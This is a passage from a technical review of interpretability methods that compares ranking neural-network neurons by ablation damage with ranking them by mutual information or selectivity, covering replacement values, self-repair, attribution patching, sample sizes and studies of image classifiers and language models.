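An analyst who measured only the target task would rank neuron B first, although removing it harms every task. The index puts neuron C above neuron A because of a drop that could easily be chance. It also exceeds 1 for neuron D, whose removal improves the other tasks. Such improvements do occur, and *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) searches specifically for "bad" neurons that inhibit a task. The difference is therefore the safer score, as long as accuracy can fall by a similar amount on each task. A yes/no task with 60% accuracy loses only 10 points when the network is reduced to guessing, while one with 95% accuracy loses 45. Dividing each drop by the gap between normal accuracy and chance makes them comparable.

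### What the replacement value does

Zero has no special meaning for most neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state. If a neuron's activation is always between 1 and 3, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the damage from setting it to zero may partly reflect how those layers respond to an unfamiliar input.

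The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is silent on 90% of inputs and has an activation of 10 on the rest has a mean of 1. This may explain why setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means in the CIFAR-10 image classifiers studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018).

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They pair each input with a similar one that has the opposite answer. If the neuron's activation is a on the input and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, replacing it with v gives a "dose" of

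λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for plural subjects and 1 for singular ones:

| Replacement | Dose on plural sentences | Dose on singular sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Mean (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Value from the paired sentence | −1 | −1 |

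In plural sentences, zeroing this neuron moves its activation past the singular value and so gives the wrong signal, but in singular sentences it exaggerates the correct one. The neuron could then look specialised for plurals, even though the network relies on it equally for both.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation and resample ablation (replacing an activation with its value on another input) delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every prompt is in English, a neuron that signals English keeps roughly its usual activation and appears unimportant. This helps isolate one narrow task but misleads an analyst who wants to know everything the neuron does.

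Means calculated separately for each token position can also leak information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that if only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Ablation then removes nothing at that position.

### Redundant neurons and compensation

Ablating neurons one at a time misses duplicates, and testing every pair is rarely possible because 10,000 neurons form about 50 million pairs. Cumulative ablation, which removes more and more neurons from the top of a ranking, does not help if the ranking comes from single ablations. Two better options are to take candidates from a ranking by mutual information, or to group neurons with strongly correlated activations and ablate each group together. Group ablation measures only the combined effect of the group, so it does not show which members matter.

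Later layers can also offset a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual attention heads on ordinary text, though it was imperfect and noisy. Part of the compensation came from a small set of neurons that normally erase the output of earlier components.

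Ahmad and colleagues argue that these later neurons are "counterweights" that oppose the earlier signal all the time, rather than switching on in response to damage. Suppose an early neuron adds 4 to the margin and a later one responds by subtracting 1. Removing the early neuron also stops the subtraction, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. The later neuron's contribution rises from −1 to 0, which looks like a repair.

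To test this, the researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed the dose on those neurons in steps and measured how much each later unit contributed to the margin. If a unit switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed roughly straight lines:

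contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the early neurons, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so true backups may still exist elsewhere. The evidence does give a reason for caution about neurons with negative damage scores, since a counterweight may look like an obstacle when ablated alone but be a normal part of how the network computes its answer.

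### Attribution patching

Direct ablation takes one forward pass per neuron for each batch of inputs. This is trivial for the digit network, which has 200 hidden neurons. But Qwen2.5-32B has about 1.77 million MLP neurons (64 layers of 27,648), so ablating each one separately on a task with ten batches would take 17.7 million passes, or about 205 days at one pass per second.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together from the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric M changes as an activation changes. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. The estimated effect of changing an activation from a to a′ is

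effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

For example, if the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in the metric is −1. Each batch needs one forward pass for each of the two versions of the inputs and one backward pass, so ten batches need 30 passes instead of 17.7 million.

The formula assumes that the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a later neuron subtracts 2 from the activation and applies ReLU, and the metric equals its output. Lowering the activation from 3 to 1 reduces the metric from 1 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 1, so the formula predicts a fall of 2, twice the real effect. For raising the activation from 1 to 3, the formula predicts no effect because the gradient at 1 is zero. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 1 to 3 gives 0.5, which yields the correct change of 1, but this requires many more passes.

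The errors in attribution patching's estimates can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for connections between components and found a correlation of only R² = 0.27. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways in which the method misses important components. Attention can be saturated, so a small change has no effect but a large one does. A component's direct effect can also nearly cancel its effect through later layers, leaving an estimate close to zero.

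Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear responses in the rest of the network. For one neuron, the largest missing term is

½ (a′ − a)² × ∂²M/∂a²

Dividing the size of the missing term by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. In one model, flagging components with scores above 0.3 identified 89% of those with errors over 50%, though only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Adding the missing term usually helped, but on one task it raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%, because the changes in activation were too large. The score can also miss sharp corners, as in the ReLU example, where the second derivative is zero at both 1 and 3.

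For MLP neurons recorded after the nonlinear function, the correction reduced errors by only 2–7%, which Zhang and Wang attribute to a nearly linear response. Attribution patching is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist such neurons, but the analyst should still ablate the shortlisted neurons.

### Language, reasoning and separate sets of neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used this combination to look for specialised neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language (8), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The experiment had four steps:

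1. Score every MLP neuron on each task by attribution patching, at the last token before the answer.
2. Select the top 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.
3. Run the model on a different task, giving those neurons the activations they have on the other prompt in each pair.
4. Compare the drop in accuracy on tasks from the same domain with the drop on tasks from other domains.

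The drops, averaged over the six models, were:

| Source of the removed neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.46 points | 0.006 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | below 0.0001 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 0.021 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 0.074 |

Language neurons were the most selective. The evidence is weaker for physical reasoning, where ablation did more damage to other domains, and for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

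The size of these drops depends heavily on the replacement value. Using an activation from the paired prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 19.6 points with paired-prompt activations, 8.5 with zero ablation and 6.2 with mean ablation.

Replacing activations with those from the paired prompt could also make damage to other domains look too small. A neuron that helps the model read any English question would have nearly the same activation for "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", so swapping the two would change almost nothing. As a check, zero and mean ablation of the language neurons still lower scores in other domains by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, respectively.

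Ablating more neurons also makes the damage less specific to a domain. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons did about 13 times as much damage within their domain as outside it. For the top 5%, the ratio was 2.6, because the larger sets included more neurons that many tasks share.

Han and colleagues also checked whether similar wording could explain the pattern. They grouped tasks by shared neurons and compared the groups with the four domains, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping by the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, showed clear grouping only for language.

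The label "language" may still be too broad. Five of the eight language tasks depend on whether a word is singular or plural, so many of these neurons may specialise in grammatical number. The experiment also doesn't show that each of the 1,311 or more neurons matters, because it removes them all at once.

### Matched random controls

Some classes are more sensitive to ablation than others, so a large drop in accuracy on one class does not necessarily mean that the ablated neurons specialise in it. When Meyes and colleagues disabled a random half of the units in the first layer of a network that classifies handwritten Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one class and 0.4 on another.

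Han and colleagues do not report ablating random neurons, but their comparisons between domains rule out the possibility that removing any set of neurons would harm language tasks as much. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered language task scores by only 0.38 points on average. However, language neurons were more common in early layers than neurons from other domains were, and removing any neurons from those layers might harm performance on language tasks. Testing this would require ablating a control set with as many neurons in each layer as the language set.

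Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used such a control to study "Rosetta neurons", which have similar activation patterns in independently trained models. They set all 2,672 Rosetta neurons among Pythia-160M's 36,864 MLP neurons to zero and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. They repeated the test with five random sets of other neurons, each with the same number per layer as the Rosetta set. Removing the Rosetta neurons worsened the model's predictions far more than removing the random sets did.

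This shows that Rosetta neurons are important in general, not that they specialise in a task. To test for specialisation, the analyst would compute the score S for the selected neurons and for each random set. Five random sets give only a rough comparison, because a selected set no different from the controls would still score highest one time in six. With 19 sets, this would happen one time in 20. It also helps to match the random neurons to the selected ones on how often they fire and how large their activations are, because zeroing a very active neuron changes the network more.

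### How many test items a one-point drop needs

Damage estimates contain sampling error, just as information estimates do. Testing the network on the same items before and after ablation reduces this error, because only the items whose result changes matter. Let b be the proportion that become wrong and c the proportion that become right. The number of independent items needed is about

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

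The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. For a drop of one percentage point:

| Become wrong | Become right | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | about 780 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,350 |
| 6% | 5% | about 8,630 |

With different items for the two runs, detecting a fall from 85% to 84% would take about 20,600 items per run.

A specialisation score needs more data because it compares two drops, each with its own error. If ablation changes 2% of answers on the target task from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, and the other task has equally noisy results but no average drop, each task needs about 4,700 items. Testing many neurons also raises the requirement. With a significance threshold of 0.05/10,000, detecting the one-point drop on a single task in the second row needs about 8,700 items instead of 2,350.

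For most neurons in a large model, ablating one alone probably lowers accuracy by far less than one point. The margin is therefore a better metric for ranking them, because it can show small changes that don't flip an answer. As with mutual information, the analyst should report the damage on data not used for the selection.

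## Comparisons in image classifiers

If a classifier relies on the neurons that carry the most information about its classes, ranking neurons by mutual information and ranking them by ablation should select similar neurons. Researchers have compared the two rankings in image classifiers since 2018, and the first results suggested almost no agreement. Later work traced part of the disagreement to how researchers measured the damage from ablation and to mixing neurons from different layers.

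Many of these classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each set produces a map of activations called a channel. The studies treat a channel as one neuron and usually average its activations over the image.

### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues studied three networks with ReLU neurons: a fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They calculated each neuron's selectivity index with the formula that Meyes and colleagues later applied to mean activations. Then they set the neuron to zero and measured how much the network's performance on test images dropped.

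The index barely predicted how much damage removing a neuron did. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between index and damage was 0.095, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective neuron tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

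A neuron with a low selectivity index can still carry a lot of information. In the digit network, the idealised neuron that fires on every digit from 5 to 9 carries about twice as much information about the digit as the one that fires only on sevens, but its index is only 0.38, compared with 1 for the sevens neuron. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage, although they saw some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

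Single neurons might matter so little because networks that generalise well seem to depend less on any one of them. Another experiment removed neurons cumulatively, in random order, from networks trained on true labels and from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

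Batch normalisation, a training method that keeps each neuron's inputs on a standard scale, also made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation. It lowered the channels' selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons might harm a network, and that explanations based on them could be misleading.

### Damage to single classes

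Removing a neuron that serves only one class may barely change a network's overall accuracy. In a network with 365 classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points if the other classes stay the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss of accuracy on each class separately. They used two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes.

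One AlexNet neuron responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%.

Picking out the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage from removing a neuron, because some classes lose accuracy by chance. Suppose that removing a neuron changes the answer from right to wrong on 2% of all images and from wrong to right on another 2%, regardless of class. With 365 classes and 200 test images per class, as in Places, the worst-hit class would typically lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. With 1,000 classes and 50 images per class, as in ImageNet, it would lose about 10.

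Zhou and colleagues controlled for the effect of picking the worst-hit of many classes by also removing random directions. They rotated a layer's activations at random, removed one of the resulting directions, and rotated the rest back. Removing a real neuron did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did, so the choice of class did not explain all of the damage.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several neurons together, repeatedly choosing, for each class, the neuron whose removal lowered that class's accuracy most. Averaged over the classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28% after five neurons were removed and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. They call the removed neurons "most informative", but selected them by how much their removal lowered accuracy, not by mutual information. The result shows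 that a class can depend on a few neurons, but not that ranking neurons by mutual information would find them.

Removing more selective neurons did less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to accuracy on the worst-hit class. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict which class a neuron's removal would harm most, using the neuron's selectivity for every class. On two networks not used to train it, the classifier chose the right class for 38% of neurons, far more than the 0.3% expected from guessing uniformly among 365 classes. For most neurons, though, the prediction based on their activations was wrong.

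*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some neurons mattered for most classes, others for particular classes, and some for none. But class-specific damage does not explain all of the earlier results. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is easy to detect unless other classes improve.

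### Ranking within a layer

Amjad and colleagues examined mutual information more closely in a 2018 study, revised in 2021. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 random initialisations per configuration, and rounded every activation to on or off. They then set neurons to zero cumulatively, starting with either the least or the most informative, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from a random order.

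When all the hidden neurons in a network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones first did more damage than removing neurons at random, so the less informative neurons seemed more important. The effect was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout, which silences a random selection of neurons at each training step.

The result reversed when they ranked the neurons within each layer. In ReLU networks trained without batch normalisation, removing a layer's most informative neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing its least informative neurons did less. In the second hidden layer of a FashionMNIST network, removing the 50 least informative of the 100 neurons caused almost no loss of accuracy.

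This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or changes direction when the groups are combined. Four invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | Layer | Information about the class | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 bits | 4 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 bits | 6 points |
| C | 2 | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.8 bits | 2 points |

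Within each layer, ablating the more informative neuron does more damage. Across all four neurons, however, the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.6, because both neurons in layer 2 carry more information than those in layer 1 but ablating them does less damage.

Layers in real networks differ in the same way. First-layer neurons tend to detect general features, such as strokes, that individually carry little information about the class but on which every later layer depends. Neurons in the next layer combine these into more class-specific features, and several neurons may be largely redundant with one another. In the networks trained with dropout, most first-layer neurons carried less information than any second-layer neuron, so removing the least informative neurons first removed nearly all of the first layer before affecting the second.

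A layer's total information about the class cannot increase with depth, because each layer receives only the output of the one before. Yet the information in individual neurons did increase. Amjad and colleagues suggest that redundancy explains this, since each neuron can carry more information about the class without raising the layer's total if more neurons carry the same information.

The most informative neurons in a whole network are mainly in later layers, where ablating any one neuron may do little damage. An analyst should therefore calculate the correlation between mutual information and ablation damage separately for each layer.

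### Where the within-layer result fails

The agreement between information and damage within layers depended on the type of network. It was very weak with sigmoid neurons, whose activations vary smoothly between 0 and 1. Results with batch normalisation were unclear. Those networks withstood random removals better, and removing neurons in order of information had little additional effect.

Even in ReLU networks, some of the agreement came from inactive neurons. In the third hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 neurons appeared to be active. Removing them destroyed the network's ability to classify images, while removing all the others had almost no effect. Mutual information separated the two groups well, but any measure that distinguishes active from inactive neurons would do the same, so the result does not show that mutual information can rank the active neurons correctly.

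The fourth hidden layer of the same network was highly redundant. The network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the layer's most informative neurons were removed, although 100 of those 250 were enough to keep full accuracy. Ranking neurons by ablating them one at a time would probably have missed this group.

In two other layers, the order of removal made little difference. The second layer of an MNIST network had high mutual information, which suggests redundancy. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, activations varied widely, but each neuron carried little information about the class, and Amjad and colleagues suspect synergy. They did not measure redundancy or synergy directly, so both explanations are hypotheses.

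Simpson's paradox explains only part of the conflict with the earlier results. Morcos and colleagues had looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately, and selectivity did not predict damage there either. Batch normalisation may be the reason, since they used it in those networks, and Amjad and colleagues also found no clear relationship in networks that used it. The two groups also used different architectures, and one removed neurons one at a time while the other removed them cumulatively, so these differences may have contributed too.

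### Training networks without selective neurons

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place, because it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity index

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks for each setting. For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results included:

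| α | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant change from α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | Above normal | About 25% |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by 2 points, and increasing it lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a similar network, ResNet20, lost no accuracy when its mean selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 points when it fell by a factor of about 20.

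The penalty could have moved selectivity from single neurons to weighted sums of neurons instead of reducing it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they changed little. The penalty therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network.

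These results show that networks can learn to classify images without highly selective neurons. A normally trained network might still rely on the selective neurons it has, such as a detector for sevens, even if a network trained differently can classify sevens without one. The results also do not show that informative neurons are unnecessary, because a neuron can have low selectivity and still carry a lot of information about several classes.

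In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues trained the larger ResNet50 on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then fell in the early and middle parts of the network but stayed high in the last part. Penalising selectivity from the start lowered final accuracy, while penalising it only from the fifth epoch made little difference. So selective neurons seem to help a network learn early in training, even if it can do without many of them later.

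Ranadive and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively in order of selectivity. In the early and middle parts of the network, this did less damage throughout training than removing neurons in random order, but in the last part, just before the output, it did more. Each part contains several layers, and the ranking pooled neurons from all of them, so differences between layers may also have influenced these results.

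### Probes and ablation in the same groups

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) directly compared the information neurons encode with the information the network uses, in four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each layer and class, they sorted the neurons into a four-by-four grid of equal-sized groups, by selectivity and by the overall size of their activations. Selectivity here is the difference between a neuron's average activation on that class and its average activation on other classes.

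For each group, they trained a linear probe to identify the class from the group's activations. They also set all the group's activations to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet and eight in each of the other networks.

The probes worked well with neurons that responded either much more or much less to the chosen class than to others. Removing the neurons that responded much less did not reduce the network's ability to recognise the class. Removing neurons that were both highly selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing this group lowered the ranking of the correct answer for bookcases by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where other groups also mattered.

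Hayne and colleagues did not test mutual information, but it would probably resemble the probes in this respect. Like them, it can give high scores to neurons that are inactive on a class, and it ignores the scale of the activations.

The ablation test may have missed some effects of the less responsive neurons. Suppose a neuron fires on most animals but not on juncos. Setting it to zero changes little on pictures of juncos, because it is already almost inactive there. On pictures of other animals, however, its activity might stop the network from answering "junco". Hayne and colleagues measured the correct answer's rank only on images of the chosen class, so they would not have detected the loss of this effect. Zero ablation also changes highly active neurons more than weakly active ones, which could partly explain why the highly active neurons appeared more important.

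An analyst comparing a neuron's information about a class with its importance for that class should count both missed examples and false alarms after ablating the neuron.

### What remains in dispute

The sceptical case is strongest against using class selectivity as a general guide to importance. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that selectivity in single neurons may be a distraction, and that researchers should study patterns spread over many neurons. They propose a test using curve detection. If a network relies on individual neurons that detect curves, removing those neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity for curves. If it relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a direction that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

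Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment is some evidence that individual neurons are important, but it is not conclusive because they compared neurons with random directions. A direction chosen to represent a particular feature would be a much stronger baseline.

Neither of two results that can be cited in support of single-neuron analysis justifies treating a high mutual information value as proof that a particular neuron matters. These are the large class-specific damage that Zhou and colleagues found and the agreement within layers in some of Amjad and colleagues' networks. Zhou and colleagues did not rank neurons by mutual information, and Amjad and colleagues, who did, measured overall accuracy rather than damage to each class. A more direct test would compare, within one layer, each neuron's information about a class with the damage that removing it does to that class.

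### Newer vision models

Three studies from 2026 bear on the dispute in newer or larger vision models, although none ranks neurons by mutual information. Dravid and colleagues found that Rosetta neurons, whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models, become more selective as models grow, while the remaining neurons stay less selective. The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons would have about five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by two thirds. An average over all neurons in a large model could therefore hide a small, highly selective group. This makes averages from small networks a poor guide to large ones, although it does not show that the model needs those neurons for particular classes.

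Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared choosing neurons in ResNet50 by patterns in their activations with choosing them by patterns in their contributions. They estimated the contributions from the activations and the gradients of the network's output. For each class, they found the pattern most closely correlated with it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that pattern.

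Choosing neurons by contribution destroyed recognition of the target class with fewer removals than choosing them by activation. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. This advantage is expected, because a contribution already includes an estimate of a neuron's effect on the output, but it shows that choosing by activation alone missed neurons that mattered. Melander and colleagues found the same advantage in ViT-B, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Ablation was less effective there overall, perhaps because their method of combining values across patches suits convolutional networks better.

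*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, 2026) studies a vision transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. The model is not a classifier, but the experiment addresses the same question. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that makes reconstruction worse. Singh and Krishna identified 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, then replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from a clean version of the same image. Unlike ablation, which removes a signal, this intervention repairs one.

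Restoring the 36 selective neurons made reconstruction slightly worse. Accuracy, measured by correlation with the true image, fell by a further 2.5% of the amount lost to speckle. Restoring 64 other neurons, which the researchers chose by attribution patching, recovered 44.1% of the lost accuracy on new images. Almost all of that improvement remained when they held the selective neurons at their noisy values.

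The main comparison mixes layers, much as the early studies of classifiers did. All 64 neurons chosen by attribution were in the first MLP layer, where restoration worked best, but only three of those chosen by selectivity were. Singh and Krishna therefore ran another test in deeper layers with equal numbers of neurons. Restoring the neurons chosen by attribution still recovered 18.8%, compared with −3.1% for those chosen by selectivity, so the difference between layers does not explain the result.

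The amount by which speckle changed a neuron's activation predicted recovery better than selectivity did. Restoring the 64 neurons in the first MLP layer whose activations changed most recovered 29.1%, compared with 44.7% for the attribution set on the same images and at most 5.1% for three random sets. On clean images, replacing the attribution set's activations with their means lowered the correlation by 0.042, while doing the same to similar control sets had almost no effect. The benefit did not clearly carry over to land-cover classification, where only restoring the entire first MLP layer produced a clear improvement.

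## Comparisons in language models

Language models have many more neurons than the image classifiers above, and researchers have rarely ranked the same neurons by both mutual information and ablation. More often, they select neurons that respond differently to two or more classes of text, change the activations of the whole set, and compare the damage with that from changing a control set. Such an experiment can show that selective neurons matter more than random ones, but not whether the selection missed neurons that matter even more.

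The 2026 studies below all select neurons using scores related to mutual information, not mutual information itself. These scores include differences between mean activations, firing rates, and the overlap between distributions of activations. An older study of multilingual BERT comes closer to using mutual information.

### Encoded and used grammar in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov wanted to know which of their three rankings found neurons that the model uses. The greedy ranking with a Gaussian probe is the closest of the three to a ranking by mutual information.

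To test whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons, they changed those neurons' activations and recorded which word the model then predicted. They limited this test to English, Spanish and French because they needed software to analyse the predicted words. A successful change affects only the grammatical property being tested. For example, if the selected neurons carry information about tense, "makes" should become "made", not "prepared" or "and".

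Setting neurons to zero almost never had this effect. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 of the 768 values in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, before the model's errors increased. When errors did increase, the predictions were mostly common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 removals they were mostly meaningless punctuation. In some cases, starting from the bottom of a ranking worked better than starting from the top.

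Antverg and Belinkov then shifted each neuron towards the other value of the property:

new activation = old activation + α × (mean for the other value − mean for the current value)

The factor α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the last. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 produced the intended error in 37% of predictions and an error of any kind in 49%. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced the intended error in 0% and any error in 1%.

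The two interventions differ greatly in strength. Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 1 for masculine words and −1 for feminine ones. Zeroing it on a masculine word removes its evidence about gender, but other neurons can still supply the same evidence. Shifting it with a factor of 8 moves the activation from 1 to −15, a very strong false signal. The result shows that later layers respond to these neurons, but not how much the model relies on them at their normal activations.

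The rankings also differed from each other. The table gives the share of intended errors in layer 12 at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Weights of a linear probe | Greedy Gaussian selection | Difference between class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
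| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Selecting neurons by the difference between class means usually produced a larger effect with fewer neurons. The greedy ranking, which had been best for small probes, usually did worst.

However, this comparison favours the ranking by class means. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, so this ranking places the neurons with the largest shifts first. A neuron with a small but very consistent difference can carry just as much information, but the intervention hardly shifts it.

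The most informative neurons were therefore not the ones with the largest effect, but the two properties were related. Shifting neurons from the bottom of any ranking had no effect on the output. In every case, the three rankings also shared more of their top 100 neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance.

### One neuron in a small model and a large one

Gurnee and colleagues tested single neurons that identify a context, such as French text, code in the Go programming language or patent documents. They set each neuron to zero on every token and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The loss increased in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others, so these neurons were specialised both in the context they identify and in the predictions they affect.

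Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. The increase was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which had 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but redundancy among neurons would produce this kind of decline.

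### Neurons for the meanings of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa compared sentences that use words such as "bank" in different senses, and tested whether neurons that distinguish the senses affect the output. For each word and neuron, they divided the difference between the mean activations for two senses by the standard deviation within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if the result was below 0.5 and the neuron's activation was above the median.

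This score is closely related to mutual information in simple cases. If the activations for both senses are Gaussian with the same spread, and the senses are equally common, a score of 2 corresponds to 0.49 bits and a score of 0.5 to 0.04 bits. For other distributions the two measures can disagree.

The researchers replaced the activations of sense-selective neurons at the target word with their averages over the dataset. For comparison, they did the same to sense-blind and random neurons, with equal numbers in each layer. They measured the effect as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing the activations of sense-selective neurons changed the predictions 3 to 5 times as much as replacing those of either control set. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 to 2.1.

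All these changes were very small, with a KL divergence between 0.0001 and 0.001. This is unsurprising, since the researchers removed only about 50 neurons from layers of 3,000 to 20,000. The ratios show that the selected neurons matter more than others, but not that they are necessary to the model.

A second test measured whether the damage was specific to one sense. In GPT-2, the researchers removed 142 neurons at a time and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model's predictions get worse. The results are averages over 53 words:

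| Neurons removed | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for sense B is clear, but the result for sense A is weaker than it looks. The perplexity of the sense A sentences changed by 0.55, and removing random neurons changed it by 0.64 in the other direction, so an arbitrary set of neurons can produce a change of that size.

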